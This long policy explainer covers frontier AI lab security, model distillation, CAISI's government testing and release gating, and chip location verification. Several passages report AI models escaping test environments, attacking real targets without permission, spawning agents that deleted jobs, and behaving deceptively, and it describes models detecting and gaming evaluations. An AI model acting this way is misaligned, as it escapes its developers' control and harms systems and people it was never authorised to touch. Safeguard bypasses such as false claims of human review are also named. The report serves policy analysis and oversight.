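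The federal government has mostly offered AI labs help with security. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked defence, intelligence and homeland security agencies and CAISI to work with developers against hackers and insider threats. It also called for new standards for high-security AI data centres. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to draw up physical and cyber security standards for the AI it buys. A bipartisan House bill of 2025, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, proposed that the NSA write a playbook for protecting AI from theft.

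These steps would not require every frontier lab to reach a given level of security, and BIS has withdrawn a short-lived export control on model weights. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, says the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Rosen wants the government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, which no company can buy.

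### Theft, leaks and copying through answers

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Securing model weights would not have prevented this theft of know-how by an insider.

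RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. But public cases are a poor guide to what states have taken. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

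The best-documented form of copying is distillation, which doesn't require breaking in. A developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. In September 2026, however, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American companies' models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

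The three agencies say that the companies extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, through millions of requests. To get around bans on Chinese users, the companies used resellers called "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams. Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data it acquired this way.

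They describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, a claim that is hard to judge from the volume alone. Billions of tokens are a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train a large model from scratch, but developers use another model's answers late in training, when a small amount of good material can change a model considerably. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) supports the basic charge, listing illicit distillation among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

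Distillation shortens a lab's lead but doesn't eliminate it, because the copier gets only an imitation and still has to train it. It also avoids much of the protection required by RAND's security levels, because the copier trains on answers that the lab sells. Anthropic therefore has a smaller model rewrite some of the text that Fable 5 produces while working, so that a copier learns less from it. To test this, the company trained models on its own transcripts. The rewriting clearly reduced the gains from copying in coding and cyberattack skills, but the results for biology were mixed. The company describes these defences as "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get around them.

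Anthropic acknowledges that stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive as blocking distillation makes legitimate-looking routes harder. The defences may also provoke a rival that considers distillation ordinary business. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models.

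### The racing case and the caution case

For a racer, security protects the lead a country already has. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI is becoming part of the backbone of America's economy, defence and infrastructure, and proposes a national sprint to secure it. The three agencies likewise call distillation a threat to American technological leadership. Aschenbrenner, who argued for a long lead, also wanted the labs tightly secured, since a lead is worth little if the rival can copy it.

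The caution case for protecting labs is that theft could spread dangerous models. Thiergart wants nation-state-level security to keep unsafe models from malicious governments or groups, and to contain the risk of losing control of AI while researchers work on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend (Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*). A state that stole a model might also guard it poorly, so one theft could lead to others. China's government has reasons to worry about this too. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's head of state security named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. If criminals stole either model, they could use it to attack hospitals in China as easily as in the US.

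Security also makes a deliberate slowdown possible. A lab that pauses to study its latest model gives a thief more time to copy it, and a thief who succeeds can keep developing it while the lab waits. Harjas argues that insecure labs would have no lead left to use for safety, and concludes that America shouldn't let them advance the frontier until they can withstand state hackers. Someone who favors racing could accept this whole argument and therefore support a pause.

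The last part of the caution case is the risk from the models themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems" as a risk alongside the theft of weights. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, then ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access. In ten runs, a model attacked or otherwise acted against real targets without permission. There were 19 such actions in total, and Mythos 5, running without its usual safeguards, took 17 of them.

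These incidents are weaker evidence about lab security than they may appear, because the institute had opened the connection on purpose, and Anthropic says that three other incidents it reported in July took place in an outside company's misconfigured test system. None of the accounts describes a model copying its own weights out of a lab. But they do show that models sometimes attack systems they were not meant to access, which is a good reason to build the barriers before a model tries something worse.

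Many of the barriers that make it harder for a spy or a disgruntled engineer to steal a model's weights also make it harder for a misbehaving model to send out a copy of them. Anthropic's computing clusters, for example, now block all outbound traffic by default, and the company has cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights.

### What security costs in speed

Security can slow research, and the burden rises steeply towards the highest security levels. Mehta reports Rosen's view that labs would have to isolate systems, control suppliers more strictly and restrict employees' access, which could slow model development. Guarding methods would be even more burdensome. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting methods from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication.

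Anthropic's experience gives some idea of what a lower level of security requires. From April 2026, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training work, and paused most new product features. Most teams had finished by early summer. The work delayed some areas by a few months, and the company still didn't reach the level of security needed to protect against states.

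Whether a racer should accept the delay depends on the chance of theft. Suppose that tighter security cuts the front-runner's gain in the same example from 10 points a month to 9, while the rival still gains 10. After a year, the front-runner's lead is 5.3 months instead of six. If a theft would wipe out the lead, and the new security would prevent any theft, the security increases the expected lead when the chance of theft that year would otherwise be above 11%. If it only halves the chance, the threshold rises to 20%. RAND's evidence makes a risk of that size plausible for a lab at SL3, but nobody has a reliable estimate.

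Cautious people may welcome a slower pace, so they weigh security against speed differently from people who favor racing. The two groups would both support the lower security levels but might disagree about SL5. Better engineering could narrow the disagreement. RAND thinks secure interfaces, which let staff use the weights without being able to copy them, can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

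An individual lab has less reason than the country does to slow down for the sake of security. A lab three weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor would lose its lead within a year if it alone slowed down by a tenth. It would lose customers to that competitor, while everyone would share the benefit of keeping model weights out of China. This is the best argument for Neuberger's position that the government should require better security.

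### Secrecy and power

Critics of secrecy worry that a tightly secured lab could hide dangers from people who might object to them. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on weights, with caveats on six of them, but the company redacted the caveats and didn't say which controls they affected. It also withheld specific weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. The blog's commentary calls withholding the weaknesses reasonable, since publishing them would help attackers and could put them in the training data of future models. The omission also leaves a notable gap in transparency, because the public can't tell how serious the weaknesses are.

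Secrecy can also concentrate power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize control of a country. Security measures that limit who can use a model, and who knows what it can do, would make exclusive access easier to arrange. Under the compartment scheme that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, employees also learn only what they need for their own work, so a worried engineer may not know enough to raise the alarm.

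Supporters of security can reply that outsiders can judge a model by questioning it, seeing test results and examining the lab's safeguards, all of which a lab can allow without letting anyone copy the weights. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence in an earlier risk report.

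This reply works well for weights and less well for methods. Outside reviewers may need to know how a lab trained a model to understand why it misbehaves, and a reviewer can remember a training method and take it elsewhere. Rules that protect methods at the highest levels would therefore limit outside scrutiny more than rules that protect weights would. They would also make it harder to verify an agreed slowdown like the one in *AI 2040*, which relies on openness.

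Giving outsiders access carries a risk. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview got in through a supplier, and the incidents Anthropic reported in July happened at an outside tester. After those incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber testing of unreleased models, then resumed it with conditions. Testers must normally use a sealed environment with no internet access, check it before each test, and monitor the model as it works. Ending outside tests would have been simpler, but it would have left Anthropic as the only judge of its own models.

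### Whether a secure lab would go faster

A lab that no longer fears theft may feel free to train more dangerous models. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found something similar in their model of risky technology, in which states take more risks once the technology becomes safer. Companies' own safety policies could encourage this behavior. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies, which generally list dangerous capabilities and the protections required for a model that has them, including security for its weights. Under such a policy, better security can remove an obstacle to the next model.

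This worry would be stronger if poor security were holding the labs back now. The labs have kept building more capable models at around SL3, although Anthropic admits that it can't stop the most capable attackers. Poor security may even encourage labs to hurry, since a lab that expects its secrets to be stolen has a reason to profit from them quickly. Better security gives a lab the option of slowing down, but the lab may choose to use its lead in other ways.

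### Design choices

A rule that requires labs to reach a given security level before they train or use a model above some threshold of danger will slow them whenever their security falls behind. If they can continue while they improve their security, the rule mainly protects the lead. Harjas's argument supports the stricter version. A national sprint like Nevo's could fit either version, and would reduce delays under the stricter one by getting the labs to SL5 sooner.

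Who pays for security also affects how fast the labs can move. A requirement that applied to every lab would spread the cost among them, and they wouldn't have to slow down as much if the government supplied secure data centres, vetting and intelligence. A racer would prefer this arrangement, and so would a cautious person who thinks the labs will otherwise refuse to do the security work.

A measure written only to stop foreign spies could miss the danger from models inside the lab. At Anthropic, an employee whose AI use was not being logged once gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive cluster. The agent launched other agents without permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. The company learned of this from the damage. To serve caution fully, security rules would have to cover the lab's own agents and require that a human or a separate system review records of their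 activity.

Security rules also need to protect people who report problems. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. It lets developers redact published safety documents for security reasons, but requires them to explain the redactions and keep the full versions for five years. A federal security rule could add inspectors with security clearances to read the full versions, and give staff a legal way to bring them secret information. Without one, an engineer who discovered that a model was unsafe might have to either stay silent or break the security rules.

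## Government tests of models for biological and cyber risk

How tightly a lab should guard a model depends on what the model can do. Since 2024, some American labs have let the federal government test their models before release. The government mainly tests whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into computer systems.

Testing a model is different from gating it, which means holding the model back if the test result is bad. CAISI tests models but can't stop a lab from releasing one. Other parts of the government restricted models from two companies in the summer of 2026 without first publishing a standard that either company could try to meet.

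### CAISI's mission and agreements

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and made it the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025). Lutnick described the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The new name dropped "safety", but MacKenzie thought the institute's core mission continued (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). After Trump's order on vocabulary in September 2026, the official name became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according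 to the NIST source of the same title.

Under its mission statement, CAISI must focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which would suit someone who favors caution. Its other tasks would suit someone who favors racing. It must assess adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, track the international competition, and protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

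OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in 2024. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* treated this as part of a wider change of direction. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the two older agreements had been renegotiated to bring them into line with Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Meta was not among the five companies.

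CAISI's position is insecure. It has no permanent legal standing, according to SecureWorld. Its previous director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to the company. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). The administration has been fighting Anthropic in court over other matters, so outsiders may reasonably wonder whether CAISI could publish a result about Anthropic that the White House disliked.

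### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins when a lab agrees to it, and no law requires a lab to agree. Under the agreements, CAISI can examine a model before and after release, including in classified facilities. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes the leading companies as voluntary partners.

Labs often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who asked an ordinary version for help with a pathogen would mostly learn how well it refuses. CAISI also needs to know what the model could do if the refusals failed, because users keep finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards entirely.

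CAISI can also test a model's safeguards. Its work with Anthropic revealed that people could get past them by claiming that a human review had already taken place, or by substituting characters. SecureWorld reports that Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses.

For biology, CAISI measures how well a model predicts and designs biological molecules, among other things. Many tests in this field are exams. On one test of virology skills, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 38.6% against a human average of 22.6%, according to a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Uplift studies compare how well people do with access to a model against a group without it. They are slower than exams but more realistic. In late 2026 NIST was asking for comments on a draft guide to such studies by 22 February 2027.

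CAISI's cyber tests cover several stages of an attack. They measure whether a model can find unknown software flaws, whether it can turn a flaw into an exploit (a working attack), and how much of the remaining work it can automate.

The lab and a fairly small group of officials see the results first. Experts from several agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and CAISI writes briefings and memos for the rest of the government. The 2024 agreements made no provision for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the public may see none of the results.

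In June 2026 CAISI temporarily stopped even its voluntary publications. Officials had told it to pause public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By mid-July CAISI was publishing again, with two assessments in a week, both of Chinese models.

After a test, the lab largely decides whether to retrain the model, add safeguards, delay the release, limit access, or carry on as planned. NIST describes the product improvements that come out of testing as voluntary.

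### A biology trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial, is the best test so far of whether AI helps amateurs in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 novices worked on a series of tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet.

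In the AI group, 5.2% of people (about four) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a great help).

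The trial is good evidence that a model's high exam score overstates what a beginner can do with its help. A model can answer virology questions better than most people and still be unable to improve a novice's manual skill or notice that a cell culture looks wrong. But the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might lack only the knowledge. It also tested models that the labs have since replaced several times.

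Timing is a bigger problem for a government tester. The novices worked from June to August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. A tester with a few weeks before release can't run a trial like this and has to use exams and computer tasks instead, which proved to be a poor guide to laboratory success in the trial.

### A cyber evaluation of Kimi K3

Cyber tests are easier to run because the real task takes place on a computer. On 23 July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It used ExploitBench, a benchmark that gives a model a software vulnerability and measures whether the model can build a complete exploit for it (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading US models, which the agencies didn't name, averaged 76.2%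 (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but it concerns only building exploits, which is one part of an attack. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw, so it doesn't measure how well the model finds flaws. It also doesn't measure whether the model could get through a whole network undetected. A model that is bad at building exploits could still help a skilled attacker with the other stages.

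Assessments of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, depended heavily on the choice of test. Z.ai released it in June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, though behind the US frontier. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) credited it with matching the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and reported confusion across the industry about how to measure AI risk.

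Estimates of GLM-5.2's cyber skills range from unimpressive to worrying. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports that the model solved none of the challenges in a suite of long, multi-stage attacks, though it often completed the first stage or two. Irregular still placed its overall cyber ability in the range of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out between December 2025 and February 2026, but found it less reliable. This fits UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

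A score can also go out of date in weeks. On 14 August, three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) put close to the American frontier in hacking. Anyone who had read the Kimi K3 result as a measure of China's ability, rather than one company's, would have underestimated the risk.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the US models tested. GLM-5.2 seemed to have stronger safeguards than other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST (2026) notes that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, so the most important result for such a model is what it can do without them.

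Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional, and that Chinese models' awareness of evaluations had risen within months from almost nothing to near the American level. A model that hides an ability will look safer than it is. CAISI has also studied the opposite error, in which a model cheats on a task and gets credit for a skill it doesn't have.

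### Why racers and cautious people both want the tests

A racer wants the government to know what the country's own models can do, so that it can use them. The June 2026 executive order calls for agencies to give critical infrastructure operators access to cybersecurity tools, including the strongest frontier models where appropriate. It names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair. Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials can do all of this better if they know which models are good at finding flaws.

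Racers also want to expose the weaknesses of rival products. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing its research (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that CAISI's research on security holes in DeepSeek's models helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms, and that published results help American developers. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release.

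Publishing such comparisons affects the race as well as the market. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right about how states react to the gap between them, the US government might be calmed by news that Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as American models, but might rush on hearing that open models are now no more than four months behind. A tester who reports both findings honestly can't control which one people act on.

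For a cautious person, the main benefit of early testing is time. If testers find that a model can break into a common type of server, its developer can strengthen the safeguards and server owners can fix the weakness before criminals can use the model. The order's 30-day preview allows time for this. The developer then shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, before releasing it to the public, so defenders could have more than a month.

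However, the secret benchmark that decides which models qualify for this preview under the White House order measures only cyber ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could therefore not qualify. Government testing for biological risk depends mostly on CAISI's voluntary agreements.

### Whether the government can delay a release

The June order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. According to Just Security, the president would have needed a law to impose such requirements, either an existing one, which the order doesn't cite, or a new one from Congress.

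Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The only practical way to comply was to switch off both models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts that officials had already tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, and that one said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems. The block was temporary, and by November Anthropic was selling a newer version of Fable.

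OpenAI was more accommodating. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of launching it widely, and said the government had requested this. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic worked as a threat to every other lab. It also concludes that a programme described as voluntary had become a system of approval, and the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) agrees.

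The legal basis for the Anthropic order is doubtful. Commerce issued it as a private letter telling the company it needed a licence for certain exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules cover the release of technology to foreigners, but Fable's users receive only answers to their questions, never the weights or the code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules. Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because users can copy a model through distillation. But the rules let companies give foreigners in the United States the runnable form of a program, even though an expert could reconstruct the source code from it. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

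The order also called for a framework setting out how companies would share models with the government. The administration finished it in early August and was still keeping it secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic uncertainties about which models the framework covers and who may read it. No rule published since May 2026 makes a model's release depend on a test result, but the government has shown that it can delay a release by request or by an export order.

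Both racers and cautious people have objected to this. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limiting releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. Transformer says dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this version arbitrary because officials acted on a report of a jailbreak, apparently from Amazon, rather than on formal tests or agreed thresholds. The James Madison Institute supports voluntary testing but expects any compulsory choke point to become a political tool. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether officials might use the review period to extract concessions from developers.

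Stratfor's warning applies more to sales than to research. A lab that can't release a model can still use it internally to build the next one, so a 12-day delay, as with GPT-5.6, need not shorten the country's lead by 12 days. A rule that stopped training would slow the country far more. But a delayed release can lose the lab customers, especially abroad, where buyers may worry that Washington could switch off a product they depend on.

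### Labs that held back their own models

Labs also withhold models because of their own tests. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's alignment standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than earlier models and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision probably delayed its next model by only weeks.

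Z.ai also used a gate. It announced that it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that it would use the time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. The delay gave defenders a little warning, but once the weights are public, nobody can recall them and users can remove the safeguards.

| Model | Who decided | What prompted the decision | What happened |
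|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department | A reported jailbreak | Anthropic withdrew both from all customers |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | A preview of the model for officials | Trusted partners only, with approval for a wide launch 12 days later |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Z.ai | Its skill at hacking | A two-week delay before publishing the weights |
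| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Internal alignment tests | OpenAI shelved the model |

A lab knows its model better than any outsider, and can act without a court case or a new law. But it can lose customers by holding a model back, just as it can by tightening security. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. That is to its credit, but OpenAI also sets the standard, runs the test and decides whether the model has passed, so it could relax the standard the next time a rival is a few weeks ahead.

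### Whether the tests leave out loss of control

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved, not because of weapons or customers who might misuse it. Critics of CAISI's mission say it neglects this kind of concern, and that by concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as biological and cyber threats, the government may miss a model that deceives its developers or escapes their control. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack.

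The first reply is that cyber tests cover part of the danger from misbehaving models. A model trying to escape from a lab would probably have to break into computers, so a test of hacking skill helps to show how much damage it could do. Such tests can also catch misbehaviour. The UK AISI, for example, found that models had attacked real targets without permission during an ordinary hacking challenge. CAISI also has a team working on agent security, and it looks at reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers intended.

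Defenders of the narrow mission can add that tests for loss of control are less reliable. Testers can check whether a model can write an exploit, but it is much harder to establish whether it would act against its users outside a test, particularly when the model can detect that it is being tested. If the government blocked a model on such weak evidence, the company could justifiably complain, and the next test result would be less credible.

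These are good reasons to be careful about gating on such tests, but not to leave the tests out. Two models with the same hacking score can differ greatly in how often they hack without permission, and a government that measured only the skill would treat them alike. OpenAI evidently trusted its own alignment tests enough to give up a planned release. CAISI could run similar tests and share the results with the lab, but keep them out of any compulsory threshold until the methods improve. The mission statement seems to allow this, since it lists biological, chemical and cyber risks only as examples.

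### When a bad result changes a release

SecureWorld proposes judging CAISI by whether its assessments change what labs release and how, rather than by how many models it has tested. Suppose that 10 models out of 100 are dangerous, and that a test flags eight of them along with nine of the 90 safe ones. If nobody acts on the results, all 10 dangerous models are released, and officials have only learned what to expect. If flagged models are blocked, only two dangerous models are released, but nine safe ones are blocked too.

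These invented figures show how racers and cautious people could agree on every detail of the test and still disagree about the threshold for calling a model dangerous. Racers would mind the nine harmless models most and want a higher threshold, while cautious people would worry about the two that got through and want a lower one. If the threshold is secret, like the one in the June order, neither group can tell whose preference it reflects.

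The timing of tests also matters. CAISI's agreements centre on the period just before release, but a lab may have been using the model internally for weeks by then. A cautious person who worries about theft, or about a model misbehaving inside the lab, would therefore want tests before wide internal use. Racers would resist these earlier tests more strongly than tests before release, because a lab uses its current model internally to build the next one.

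Congress could settle who has the power to stop a model's release. The Center for American Progress wants a law that lets the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review, and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. This would give people who favor caution a way to hold back a model. It would also protect those who favor racing from having a model blocked indefinitely or because the president disliked the company that built it.

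Such a law would also have to specify what happens if the testers run out of time. If the lab may then go ahead, slow testing doesn't delay it, but a dangerous model may go unexamined. If the lab must wait, any shortage of testers slows the whole industry. On 30 September 2026, all six of CAISI's teams were listed as not hiring. A racer who accepted compulsory testing would have good reason to want CAISI to have more staff, and so would anyone who wanted its tests to be thorough.

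## Verifying where AI chips are

Government testers can examine only the models that developers hand over or publish. Someone with enough advanced chips can train or run a model in secret, so both racers and cautious people have reason to want to know where the chips are. An export licence names a destination, but chips often pass through distributors and small resellers, and BIS has few ways to check where they end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia isn't responsible for what happens after a resale unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips.

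### How delay limits distance

The cheapest way to check a chip's location relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known position picks a random number and signs it digitally, so the chip can verify that the message is genuine. The server sends the signed number to the chip and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. When the reply arrives, the server stops the timer and checks the chip's signature. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is random, and a different chip can't answer because it has a different key.

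The signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 ms, the signal had at most 5 ms in each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A smuggler might place the chip farther away by using a radio link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. At that speed the limit is 1,500 km, and no technology can extend it. A chip that hasn't been smuggled is usually much closer than either limit, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to respond.

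The two limits can lead to different conclusions. Kunming, in China, is almost 1,300 km from Bangkok, so a 10 ms reply to a server in Bangkok would rule out Kunming by the fibre figure but not by the vacuum figure. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 ms, it is within 300 km even by the vacuum figure. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 17 ms.

The operator of a chip can make it seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. Regulators should therefore ask for proof that a chip is near its approved site and count a slow reply as a failure. If they asked only for proof that it wasn't near a server in China, a smuggler could pass the check by delaying the reply.

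With several servers, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, which uses past measurements to estimate the chip's most likely position. This gives a smaller area but assumes normal network traffic, which a smuggler could disrupt. The paper treats such network methods as complementary evidence that is insufficient on its own.

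*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of location checks by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an AI safety campaign group, puts the checks' accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the method "relatively low precision". Both can be right, because the precision depends on how close the chip is to the nearest server. To show that a chip is within 50 miles of a server, a signal must travel through fibre to the chip and back in no more than 0.8 ms, including the time the chip takes to respond. That may be possible for a data centre in the same city as a server, but not for one several hundred kilometres away.

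Avellar and Grunewald report an estimate that the firmware, the basic software that runs a chip, would cost less than $1 million to develop, and that the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version of the firmware for Nvidia's H100 chip.

### What a location check can't show

A chip replies to a location check in the same way whether it is training a model to design pathogens or processing hospital scans, so the reply does not show what the chip is being used for.

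Location verification also doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips will pass every location check because they never left Malaysia. Chips that a front company keeps at the approved address will pass too.

The method works only while a chip is switched on and connected, so it misses chips in ships, warehouses and air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks. Chips that break also stop responding. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. A smuggler could therefore claim that a few hundred missing chips had failed, unless owners had to hand over the dead ones.

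Finally, the result is reliable only if the keys and servers are secure. The server measures the distance to whatever holds the secret key, so if someone copied the key, another machine near the server could answer for a chip in China. Someone who controlled the server could also record false times.

### Inspections, returns and attestations

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with export records. They don't need to check every chip. If a tenth of the chips at a large site are missing, a random sample of 30 serial numbers has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need a sample of about 300 to reach 95%.

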